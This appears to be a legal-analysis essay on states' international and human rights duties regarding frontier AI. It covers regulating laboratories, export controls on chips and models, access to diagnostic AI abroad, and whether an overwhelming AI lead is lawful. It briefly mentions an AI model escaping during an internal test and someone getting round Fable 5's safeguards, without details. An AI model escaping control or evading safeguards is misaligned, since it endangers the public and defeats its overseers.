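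State A's duties under the right to life also differ between the two dangers. It can license and inspect laboratories on its own territory, but it has no such authority over its rival's, so its main lawful option there is to seek an agreement. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2001 order in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Ireland and the United Kingdom that "prudence and caution" required them to cooperate over the risks of a nuclear fuel plant.

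Fear of a rival might justify State A in refusing to pause alone for a long time, but not in omitting safeguards that take a few days, such as disconnecting a dangerous test from the internet.

### What State A would have to do

Druzin and colleagues argue from the European cases that states have a continuing duty to assess the risks of AI and to pass laws that deter threats to life. If people die, the state must also investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute those responsible. The article leaves the form of regulation open, and the European Court gives governments some freedom to choose it. State A might meet the duty by licensing the largest training runs, setting security standards, requiring outside tests and giving a regulator the power to stop a run.

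When the risk is human extinction, none of this requires a duty to people abroad, because State A's own residents would die too. They are within its jurisdiction on every view, including the strict American reading of the ICCPR. That removes the largest difficulty in the hospital patient's case, but others remain. The United States denies that the covenant obliges it to guard against foreseeable threats from private companies, and China has not ratified the covenant. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law. The ban on arbitrary killing is certainly customary law, but it is less clear that custom also requires a state to license dangerous industries.

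If State A protected its own residents from extinction, people in State B would also benefit. For protection from smaller disasters that happen mostly outside State A, they would have to rely on paragraph 22 of General Comment 36 or the Inter-American Court's test based on control over the source of harm. Druzin and colleagues treat that test as clearly settling the matter, but the European Court declined to adopt it in *Duarte Agostinho*.

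The duty concerns how State A builds AI, not whether it wins the race. A government that licensed its laboratories strictly and still finished three years ahead of everyone else would have complied in full. Complying might even be easier for a leader, which can delay and still stay ahead. In the best outcome that Druzin and colleagues describe, AI becomes extremely powerful, promotes human flourishing, and "we can control it". By "we" they seem to mean humanity. In a race, though, State A's government or companies would have control, and people in State B might have good reason to fear an AI that did exactly what that government or those companies wanted.

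### The UN human rights office's June 2026 report

In July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted the resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) without a vote. Under it, the UN human rights office studied what states owe people when companies and governments develop and use AI. The office published its report on 18 June 2026, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The report is not binding, and governments did not endorse its conclusions by agreeing to the study.

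The office treats due diligence as a legal obligation of states and not merely good practice for companies. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the office traces this obligation to the *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* cases and adopts the "enhanced" standard from the Inter-American Court's 2025 climate opinion. The office argues that states should take more care because AI is opaque and increasingly autonomous, and that they cannot plead ignorance of well-documented risks such as biased algorithms.

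The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wants states to regulate AI developers and the companies that supply their infrastructure, and to give supervisors the power to demand independent audits of high-risk systems, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. A UN working group had already noted in the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that the duty to protect human rights applies to every stage of an AI system's life, which would include training.

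The report gives Druzin and colleagues some support on precaution, since the office applies the principle well outside environmental law. It recommends that states refrain from using AI in policing, border control, welfare or the armed forces, or prohibit its use there, where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. García Salamanca reads this as requiring states to show that a system is safe, instead of requiring people to prove that it has harmed them. But these recommendations, the strictest in the report, concern deployment. They do not clearly cover the danger that worries Druzin and colleagues most, which is that a laboratory could lose control of a model during a test, before deploying it.

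The office also identifies gaps between jurisdictions, where a system's data, chips and users are in different countries and no state supervises the whole system. It recommends cooperation to close these gaps. As García Salamanca points out, the office proposes no binding way to deal with a state that refuses to carry out the assessments.

### Türk's letter to governments and companies

In a speech on 7 September, Türk, who heads the office, sided with people in the industry who fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to Euronews. He called on the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He did not explain what the risk was. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that a spokeswoman for his office mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic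 institutions. Those dangers fall well short of extinction, but it would be easier to prove that they were foreseeable.

A week later he sent an open letter to countries and AI developers, warning of "irreversible change" that would affect generations to come, according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). He called self-regulation by frontier companies "nowhere near sufficient" but welcomed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development enough for safeguards to keep up.

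According to Global Issues, Türk asked the countries that host these companies to require companies to report serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do, and make human rights due diligence mandatory. He wrote that the few states that host leading companies have a "particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and hold them accountable if they do not. He named the United States and China as the countries at the forefront, and urged host states to align their rules so that competition does not drive standards down.

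Türk's claim about host states is close to what the law already supports, although his letter cannot itself create legal duties. Both the no-harm rule and the right to life require a state to regulate dangerous activities on its own territory. If the United States and China aligned their rules, as he asks, the minister's excuse about a reckless rival would also be weaker.

### The three bills in Congress

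*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The evaluations match Türk's request that governments verify what AI systems can do, and the power to block a model goes beyond his three specific requests.

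The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), campaign groups called for at least mandatory independent audits and enforceable standards set by the government, not companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act falls short of that minimum because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

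Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement resembles the licensing duty in *Öneryıldız* and comes closest to how governments regulate medicines. But it would do nothing about escapes during internal tests, like the one in July.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would reach that stage by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It goes furthest towards the accountability Türk asks for, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a large part of the time left if Coxon's former colleagues are right about the end of the decade.

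All three could protect people abroad from the worst disasters, since blocking a model capable of killing everyone protects people in every country. For lesser harms, their protection depends largely on what counts as a dangerous model. Suppose a new model is very good at attacking old software that American hospitals have replaced but French ones still use. A regulator concerned only with American security might allow it.

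A hospital in Lyon might also struggle to use the SAFE AI Act's liability rule. American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In 2016, the Supreme Court held that the European Community could not sue a tobacco company under an anti-racketeering law for injuries suffered outside the United States. So Congress would probably have to state that foreign victims can sue.

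American lawmakers have little electoral reason to protect people abroad. In the letter published by ARI, even groups that want strict regulation appealed to "our national security and the future of American communities". The problem extends beyond the United States. The UN Human Rights Council working group observed that the EU AI Act lets companies export AI systems that are banned inside the EU.

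Mandatory human rights due diligence, the third of Türk's requests, would help close this gap if it covered people abroad, because a developer would have to find out who might be hurt before it trained or released a model. Congress could achieve much of this by defining a dangerous model as one that seriously threatens life anywhere. Developers would have to run some extra tests, for instance on older software, but they already have to test whether their models can break into hospitals.

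## Withholding chips and models from other countries

A government that fears the theft of a dangerous model also has reason to worry about who buys it. State A's third act is to ban exports of advanced chips and close its best models to foreign users. The United States restricted both in 2026, though it reopened the models within three weeks. People abroad who lack access to the chips or models might have a claim under the rights to science, health or education, but international law has long left states largely free to choose their trading partners.

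### What the United States and China restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised its rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A rule from January 2025 would have extended licensing to much of the world and to some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the government never enforced it. In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed one restriction and began to review exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

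US officials have since tightened other controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It repealed the 2025 rule and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they are barred from buying.

| What needs a licence | For whom | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| US: advanced AI chips | Buyers in China, other countries under American arms embargoes and some further countries, and companies with headquarters in China, Macau or an embargoed country, wherever they operate | Military, intelligence and cyber uses |
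| US: advanced AI chips for data centres anywhere that rent out large amounts of computing power | Data centres whose customers have headquarters in China, Macau or an embargoed country | Training and running of advanced models that could threaten US security |
| US: advanced AI chips | Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except companies with American headquarters | Risk that buyers will pass the chips on |
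| China: some recommendation, speech and text-analysis technology | All foreign buyers | National economic security |
| China: seven rare earths and magnets that contain them | All foreign buyers | National security and non-proliferation |

More than 20 countries are under American arms embargoes, including Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Licensing for rented computing starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). By Nvidia's published figures, that is roughly 760 of its H100 chips, far more than a hospital needs to run a diagnostic model but far fewer than a frontier laboratory needs to train one. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted the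 recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, and warned that it might restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion.

The restriction on models was more abrupt. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), it could not sort users by nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

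Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific security concern, but that officials seemed to believe someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it. The November rule then removed the special export category for model weights, so the main evidence that Washington can withhold a model from other countries is this single order, issued by letter.

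China withholds less of the AI itself. Its companies have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, though the government added recommendation algorithms and some language technology to its list of restricted exports in 2020. China's control of minerals gives it more leverage. Since April 2025, exporters have needed licences for seven rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment.

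### The rights to science, health and education

Article 15 of the ICESCR recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The committee that monitors the covenant said in General Comment 25 (2020) that these benefits include knowledge and material things such as vaccines and instruments. It wants states to ensure equal access to applications of science, especially when people need them to enjoy another right. Software that detects tuberculosis meets that condition much more clearly than a model that writes advertisements.

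The committee also asked states to share the benefits of science with other countries, particularly developing ones, and to spread the benefits of new technologies such as AI while reducing their risks. But the comment is not binding, and the United States has not ratified the covenant, so this right gives no treaty claim against it for withholding the most advanced chips.

The same article protects authors' interests in what they create, but in 2005 the committee said in another non-binding comment that this protection belongs only to human beings. It treated companies' patents and copyrights as ordinary legal interests, which a state may limit. State A's companies may have good commercial reasons to charge for a model, but they could not invoke a human right of their own against a patient's right to health.

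The covenant also protects the rights to health and education, and AI increasingly affects both. A clinic may use a model to read scans, and a school without a physics teacher may use one as a tutor. But any obligation State A has to support these rights abroad depends on the duty to cooperate in article 2(1). The committee wrote in 1990 that this duty is "particularly incumbent upon those States which are in a position to assist others". State A is in that position, but it is doubtful that anyone can claim its help as a right, and the committee has never specified how much help a particular rich state must give.

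Cecilia Bailliet, the UN's independent expert on human rights and international solidarity, argued for equal access in her 2024 report to the UN General Assembly on AI. She wrote that solidarity requires states to share AI and its benefits, because otherwise the technology will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The moral argument is strong, because a child with tuberculosis did nothing to deserve being born far from the data centres, and letting one more clinic use a finished model usually costs its owner very little.

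As a statement of existing law it is much weaker. The expert's reports are not binding, and Western governments have usually voted against the Human Rights Council's resolutions on solidarity. The case for equal access also depends on what is being shared. Equal access to a tuberculosis model would save lives, but sharing the weights of a model that can break into hospital computer systems would put the same patients in danger. One could support sharing the first and refuse to share the second without treating anyone's life as worth less.

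In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and one by China. Both encouraged help for developing countries. The two rivals therefore accept cooperation as an aim, but the resolutions don't oblige either of them to sell or give anything.

### Sanctions, and goods that no state may block

In General Comment 8, from 1997, the committee addressed what states should not cut off from other countries through sanctions. It had seen them disrupt food and medical supplies and damage schools and hospitals, most notoriously in Iraq. It observed that humanitarian exemptions were often too narrow, letting in medicine but not, for instance, the parts needed to repair a water system.

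The committee did not condemn all sanctions, but it wanted whoever imposes them to take economic and social rights fully into account when designing them, monitor their effects, and respond to any disproportionate suffering among vulnerable people. The government under sanctions keeps its own duties to its population. The covenant still applies even when sanctions are imposed for reasons of peace and security. The comment is not binding. In a later comment on health, also non-binding, the committee went further, saying that states should never use restrictions on medicines or medical equipment "as an instrument of political and economic pressure".

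Maastricht Principle 22 turns these positions into stricter rules. States must not impose embargoes or other economic sanctions that would nullify or impair economic, social and cultural rights. If they impose sanctions to meet another international obligation, they must fully respect human rights in designing, implementing and ending them. They must also refrain "in all circumstances", with no exception for security, from embargoes on goods and services essential to meet core obligations. These are a state's obligations to secure a minimum level of each right, such as basic health care and primary schooling.

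Read literally, the first rule would forbid almost any embargo, since nearly all of them put somebody out of work. States impose sanctions too often for that to be current law. The bar on blocking essentials is narrower and better supported, because most sanctions programmes already exempt food and medicine. The bar also mentions services, which matters because a clinic usually uses an AI model over the internet without owning a copy.

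The ICJ came close to the same result in October 2018. The United States had restored its sanctions on Iran after leaving the nuclear deal. While the case continued, the Court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports to Iran of food, medicines and medical devices, and of parts and services needed for civil aviation safety. The United States had already exempted many such goods, but the Court found this was not enough, partly because banks would not handle the payments. The order was binding, but it rested on a 1955 friendship treaty, and the United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

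### The case for a right to refuse

The United States cut off trade with Nicaragua in the 1980s. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the embargo breached a friendship treaty between the two countries, but it also set out the general rule that a state without a specific legal commitment is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit". On this view, buyers in State C have no right to State A's chips, however badly they want them, just as they have no right to its oil or grain. Nor is any country expected to offer every other country its best fighter aircraft.

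Refusing to sell can also protect human rights. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese technology companies, citing their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs. EU law lets member states stop exports of surveillance tools that a buyer might use for internal repression. A government that had to treat all customers equally would have to supply secret police as well as hospitals. Both can use the same chips, and the seller has little control over how they are used after delivery.

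International law probably requires states to refuse some exports. Under the customary rule on complicity, a state must not knowingly help another to commit an unlawful act. A state therefore breaks the law if it supplies a face-recognition system to a government that it knows will use it to find and imprison members of a minority. The UN Human Rights Committee's non-binding General Comment 36 also says that states selling weapons should consider the effect on the right to life. The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons but not chips, forbids a party to transfer weapons that it knows the buyer will use for genocide or attacks on civilians. China is a party to the treaty, but the United States is not.

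These are good arguments, but they justify different amounts of withholding. The complicity argument justifies refusing a particular buyer for a known reason, but not refusing every clinic in a country because its police are brutal, much less requiring licences for chips sold to Brazil, where the Bureau suspects only that chips are diverted to others. The November rule has to be justified by security and by the general freedom to choose whether to trade.

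It is also uncertain whether the controls achieve their purpose. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China despite the controls. They base part of this estimate on trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, though the gap also includes ordinary servers. They add that suppliers have reportedly halted shipments even of servers that buyers in South-East Asia had already ordered, so the controls affect some buyers who have done nothing wrong. Evasion makes it harder to justify serious harm to bystanders, though it does not make a control unlawful.

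### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

Trade treaties are the clearest example of the specific commitments the ICJ had in mind. In article XI of the GATT, WTO members promise not to ban or restrict exports of goods to one another, except through taxes or for listed reasons. A ban on exporting chips to another member therefore breaks the treaty unless an exception covers it.

In December 2022 China used this argument against the American controls of that October when it requested consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable matter for WTO dispute settlement. No panel has ruled on the complaint, which appears to have gone no further. China would gain little from a ruling, since the United States could leave it pending on appeal, as it did with the rulings on its metal tariffs. A panel's decision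 would depend on the security exception in article XXI, which panels and the United States interpret very differently.

Trade law would also protect the wrong people. The GATT covers goods, so it applies to chips. A model that foreigners use over the internet is a service, and the WTO's treaty on services has no comparable general ban on restricting exports. A chip dealer's government may therefore have a claim even if the government of a clinic that uses a foreign model has none, and patients cannot bring a WTO case themselves.

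### Chips for a military cluster

State C's defence ministry orders 50,000 advanced chips from a company in State A to design missiles, plan cyber operations and steer swarms of drones. State A refuses the export licence and tells State C why.

Human rights law offers almost no argument against this refusal. Rights belong to people, and nobody has a right to have their army own a particular computer. Principle 22 does not support an argument either, because a missile programme is not essential to basic health care or schooling. The trade claim would probably fail too, since article XXI covers military supplies. If State C were planning to use the drones against its own citizens, State A might even have a duty to refuse.

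The case becomes slightly harder if State C offers its universities a third of the cluster for drug research and weather forecasting. Its scientists could then say that State A is keeping them from taking part in scientific progress. But the loss to any particular patient is remote, State C could buy a smaller civilian cluster, and State A could reasonably doubt that the army would keep its promise. At most, the scientists could ask State A to consider a separate civilian order fairly, which it could do by licensing the chips for a university and inspecting their use.

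### A diagnostic model that clinics already use

Suppose that 300 clinics in State C use a model from State A to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. This is realistic, since in 2021 the World Health Organization recommended such software for screening adults. The clinics take 2,000 X-rays a day, and the country's few radiologists can read 600. One afternoon, State A orders the company that runs the model to cut off foreign users at midnight. State A cites national security but gives no details.

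From the next morning 1,400 X-rays a day go unread. After 30 days the backlog is 42,000, and if 2% of those people have tuberculosis, 840 are waiting for treatment and may infect their families. (The figures are invented.)

The patients have a much stronger case than the scientists because State A has interfered with care they were already receiving. If it had never let the model out of the country, they could complain only that it had failed to help them, and the duty to help is the weakest duty a state has to people abroad. An order to switch off a working service looks like a failure to respect the right to health. The committee that monitors the ICESCR has long made a similar distinction at home, requiring much stronger reasons for a state to take away existing health care than to delay a new programme. Applying the same distinction to foreigners would be an extension by analogy, though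 a natural one.

The harm is also easy to trace, which helps the patients' case. The clinics have records of every X-ray, and State A can hardly deny that closing the model caused the backlog. Many regulators treat diagnostic software as a medical device, so the committee's objection to restricting medical equipment plausibly covers it. Principle 22 would cover the software if basic care in State C now depends on it, which would not be the case in a country with enough radiologists.

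State A's security reason is also weak here. A model that only reads X-rays poses no obvious danger. The model is more likely a general one that can also find flaws in software, as Fable 5 could, and then the danger may be real. But State A could leave the medical service running and block everything else, or give the clinics six months' notice. The Bureau wrote an exemption for systems that recommend shoes and videos, so State A could probably write one for systems that read X-rays. In June other Anthropic models stayed available, which would have reduced the disruption for many users, but a clinic might still need months to test a replacement before using it on patients.

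State A would reply that State C was careless to rely on a foreign service without a backup. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers drew the same lesson from the June order, which they called a "kill switch". State C does have a duty to protect its patients, and it should train more radiologists if it can afford to. But General Comment 8 assigns duties to both governments, and State C's mistake does not explain why State A needed to act by midnight.

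A more troubling reply is that a rule against cutting people off would discourage State A from supplying them at all. If State A had to keep serving every clinic it serves today forever, its companies might sell only at home. But a narrower rule would be enough for the patients. It would require State A to give reasons, allow time for a replacement, and keep essential medical uses open in the meantime. Hospitals already expect this from a supplier that stops making a drug.

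Jurisdiction remains the largest obstacle to the patients' claim. They live in State C, and under the strict control test State A owes them nothing under a human rights treaty, even though it gave the order on its own territory. Under the effects view, it does owe them a duty, because it knew who would lose the service and what would happen to them. Milanovic's middle position also supports their claim, since State A itself did the harm, though perhaps unintentionally. If patients die, their families could argue that the order affected the patients' right to life directly and foreseeably, as General Comment 36 requires, but State A would answer that the disease killed them and that State C failed to treat it.

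## Whether holding an overwhelming lead breaks the law by itself

Suppose State A reopens the diagnostic model to foreign clinics, guards its laboratories well and stops reading other people's messages. It still has AI systems that could shut down State B's power grid in an afternoon, and State B could not retaliate. State A has never threatened to do this. But State B's finance minister now calls State A's ambassador before each budget, and has quietly dropped a bill to tax foreign software companies. If State A is breaking international law, it can only be by having this capability, since it has not used it.

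### The freedom to arm

The strongest authority in State A's favour is *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It argued, among other things, that Nicaragua had built up far more military strength than it needed. The judges declined to consider whether the build-up was excessive. They wrote in paragraph 269 that "there are no rules, other than such rules as may be accepted" by a state, by treaty or otherwise, that limit its level of armaments, and that this holds for all states without exception.

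Most of State A's lead consists of data centres, chips and engineers, which are not armaments in the usual sense. That probably helps State A, since it would be odd if it could build as many missiles as it liked but needed a legal basis to build a better language model. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor held that restrictions on a state's independence "cannot be presumed", so a state may generally do what no rule forbids.

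The words "or otherwise" in paragraph 269 leave room for customary rules and for decisions of the UN Security Council, which ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons in 1991. The United States and China can each veto such an order. The paragraph also concerns only how much power a state may have, so State A would still have duties to prevent theft and loss of control, however far ahead it was.

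### Possession, threat and use

In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments cited paragraph 269 to argue that they were free to do anything no rule prohibited. The International Court of Justice (1996) recorded in its advisory opinion that their opponents replied that the paragraph was about possessing arms and did not apply to threatening or using them. That was a good reply on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but it does not help State B, which is complaining about possession.

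The Court did not need to settle that argument, because the nuclear powers accepted, or did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricted them. According to its *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the International Court of Justice concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether either might be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. The disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will overstates the opinion when it summarises it as a ruling that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal". The Court did not rule that merely having them is unlawful.

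The Court did consider some states' argument that possessing nuclear weapons amounts to a threat. It answered, in paragraph 48, that possession may justify an inference that a state is prepared to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if others believe it would. Whether this is an unlawful threat depends on whether the force the state has in mind would be aimed at another country's territory or political independence, or would go beyond what self-defence allows. This passage helps State B more than any other in the opinion, because the Court left open that possession might sometimes be part of a threat. But State B would have to identify the use of force that State A envisages, and there may not be one.

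### The Human Rights Committee on new weapons

The Human Rights Committee was less permissive in its non-binding General Comment 36. Under paragraph 65, states that study, develop or acquire weapons must always consider their effect on the right to life. The paragraph's main example is autonomous weapons, which the Committee says must be lawful to use.

Paragraph 66 concerns weapons of mass destruction, and nuclear weapons in particular. The Committee considers threatening or using them incompatible with respect for the right to life. It also wants states not to develop, acquire or stockpile them, and to destroy existing stocks. If that were binding law for every kind of weapon, paragraph 269 would no longer be correct.

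However, the Committee added that states must do this "in accordance with their international obligations", which can be read as requiring them to give up only what they have already agreed to give up. Paragraph 66 also fits AI badly, because it describes weapons that are indiscriminate and kill on a catastrophic scale. A model that can switch off one chosen power station is alarming partly because it can target so precisely. An AI system built to design and release a plague would fit better, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which binds both the United States and China, already forbids them to develop such a weapon.

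Paragraph 65 fits AI better but requires less. A state that reviews each new weapon and rejects any it could not use lawfully may still end up with an arsenal nobody can resist.

Some governments deny that the right to life governs arsenals at all. The International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that some states had argued before it that the ICCPR mentions neither war nor weapons and was never meant to regulate nuclear arms. In 2017 the United States objected to the draft of General Comment 36 on the related ground that the law of armed conflict governs the conduct of hostilities. That July, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join the new treaty banning nuclear weapons and did not accept that it contributed to customary law. The ICCPR does not bind China, except in Hong Kong and Macao.

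### Self-determination, equality and non-intervention

Three other rules protect a country's ability to govern itself, and State B has a better chance of succeeding under them than under the law on weapons.

The right to self-determination looks the most promising. Article 1, which sets it out, is identical in the two Covenants, so the United States and China have each accepted it by treaty. The right belongs to peoples, and the Human Rights Committee wrote in 1984 that states owe duties under Article 1 to peoples abroad as well as their own, and must not interfere in other states' internal affairs in ways that harm the exercise of the right. State B therefore would not have to show that State A had effective control over anyone.

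The General Assembly declared in 1970 that "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" violate self-determination. The governments that agreed the text were thinking of colonies, whose people had no government of their own to choose, so the word "domination" fits State B's case less well than it seems to. State B's people still elect a parliament, and its ministers could pass the software tax tomorrow. The ministers are afraid of what might follow, but State A has not told them that anything would. The word would fit much better if State A's ambassador began to decide who could be State B's finance minister.

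Sovereign equality, in article 2(1) of the UN Charter, helps State B the least. It makes states equal in law, so State B has the same right as State A to conclude treaties and to vote in the General Assembly. The 1970 declaration describes states as equal "notwithstanding differences of an economic, social, political or other nature", which presupposes that some will be much stronger than others. The Charter itself gives five countries a permanent veto in the Security Council. State A would violate this principle by claiming legal rights over State B that State B did not have over it, but not merely by having better machines.

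The rule against intervention has the clearest test, again from the Nicaragua case. An intervention is unlawful if it concerns a matter that each state may decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy, and uses coercion to influence that decision. The International Court of Justice found that American support for the contras met both conditions because the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua's government on such matters. The court did not have to decide whether the United States also wanted to overthrow that government.

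The Court did not, however, treat the economic pressure on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. The United States had ended its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and then imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these steps were lawful separately but argued that together they amounted to intervention. Since the Court rejected that argument, State A may be free to do more than hold its lead. It could perhaps stop selling chips to State B because it disliked the software tax without breaking the rule against intervention, although it might break a trade treaty.

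The ruling may not extend to a country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all depend on State A's systems. Nicaragua could look for other buyers for its sugar, but a cut-off might leave State B with no way to keep its grid running. That would be much closer to coercion than a lower quota, and the judges ruled only on the measures in front of them. Even so, State A would have to act, or at least threaten to, before the question of coercion arose.

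### Whether a lead can be a standing threat

Each of these rules forbids conduct, and State A relies on that. State B's best argument is that holding a lead no other state can counter is itself a kind of conduct.

A state can threaten another without saying anything. A shopkeeper will offer money to a man who sits in his shop every Friday with a gun on his knees, even if the man never asks for it. The law forbids threats because they take away a state's free choice, and State B's ministers lose that choice whether they fear what State A has announced or only what it can do. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and nothing would stop him.

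Ordinary military power comes with some restraints. A nuclear state that attacks another risks retaliation, and a fleet takes days to arrive, in plain view. State A would face no retaliation, and it could act within minutes through software already inside State B's grid, then deny it. State B cannot tell whether it is at peace or about to be attacked. State A also chose this position by continuing to build long after it could defend itself, knowing what its neighbours would conclude.

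This argument is persuasive about what is wrong with AI dominance, but it probably fails as an account of current law. The main obstacle is again the Nicaragua case. The United States held military exercises near Nicaragua's borders while it was arming the contra rebels, and the Court was not satisfied that those exercises, in the circumstances, breached the ban on threatening force. If they did not count as a threat, a data centre that no one has threatened to use is unlikely to.

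The argument would also apply to many other countries. India could ruin Bhutan and France could ruin Monaco, but neither breaks the law by being large. State B could reply that India and France would lose some reputation or trade by doing so, while State A would lose none. But this is a difference of degree, and nobody has proposed a workable threshold.

It is also unclear what State A would have to do to comply. A state that is breaking the law must normally stop, which here could mean deleting its models. But State A might have gained its lead overnight through a research discovery, and deleting the models could give the lead to a worse government. State A could instead take milder steps, such as publicly promising never to use its systems against State B's infrastructure, letting inspectors check for hidden access, or sharing control of its most dangerous models with other countries. These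 steps are worth negotiating, but no existing rule clearly requires them.

The argument does support a narrower claim, that a large enough lead changes what counts as a threat. If Luxembourg's ambassador tells a minister that his government "would be disappointed" by a tax, that is ordinary diplomacy. The same words might be a threat from a state that can shut off the minister's country's electricity, especially on the morning after an unexplained ten-minute power cut. The table applies this to four things State A might do about the software tax.

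| What happens | Intervention | Threat or use of force | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B's ministers drop the bill unprompted | No breach | No breach | Probably no breach |
| State A stops selling chips to State B until it drops the bill | Probably no breach, unless State B cannot do without them | No breach | Probably no breach |
| State A's ambassador hints that the grid may fail if the bill passes | Breach | Breach if a shutdown would be serious enough to count as force | Probably a breach |
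| State A shuts down the grid, and hospital patients die | Breach | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |

State A's lead matters most in the third row, because a hinted threat works only if the listener believes the speaker could carry it out. State B will worry more about the first row, because a state with a large enough lead may never need to do more than that row describes.

### Why human rights law has trouble with power

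An ordinary human rights complaint must identify a person, a right and something that a state did or failed to do. The Human Rights Committee applied this test strictly in *E.W. v the Netherlands* (1993). More than 6,000 Dutch citizens had complained that the Netherlands put their lives at risk by agreeing to station American nuclear cruise missiles at an air base. The missiles never arrived, because the superpowers agreed to scrap them. The Committee found the complaint inadmissible because the preparations had not made the complainants victims of a violation of the right to life, or put them in imminent prospect of one. State B's residents would have an even weaker case against data centres in another country.

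This way of handling complaints has advantages, because a court can establish whether police beat a prisoner and can order the state to pay him, but cannot easily measure how much less free a parliament has become. However, it also makes human rights law much better at dealing with the abuse of power than with its concentration.

Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, argues that human rights law's focus on individuals can distract from the larger problem. A British man, for example, relied on his right to private life to challenge police use of face recognition. Such a case can protect people from one unjustified intrusion, but it does not address the economy of data collection that made the technology so common. Su wrote when general AI still seemed far off, and her examples are mostly welfare systems and police software, but her criticism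 applies even more strongly to one state's power over all the others.

Su also warns of co-optation, in which the institutions that human rights law is supposed to restrain adopt its language and reduce it to paperwork. Nevsun, the Canadian company that owned the Bisha mine in Eritrea, had a human rights policy, and in 2015 an auditor concluded that the risk of child labour at the mine was remote. Eritrean workers who alleged torture sued Nevsun in Canada, and in 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada allowed their case to proceed there. Su expects similar trouble with AI audits, because a company can use a good score to dismiss complaints from people it has harmed, and because auditors seldom ask whether the system should have been built at all.

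State A could pass all such audits without reducing its lead. It could test every model for bias, publish the results and appoint a human rights officer in every laboratory. Doing so might even strengthen its position, since other governments would find it harder to object.

Governments can co-opt the language of rights too. Su discusses "AI nationalism", the investor Ian Hogarth's term for governments' efforts to build their own AI industries for the sake of political independence. She quotes President Macron, who has argued that France must be among the leaders in AI to defend its approach to privacy and individual freedom. China's first national statement on AI ethics also refers to human rights. If every government says it must lead in AI to protect its values, human rights become another reason to compete for the lead.

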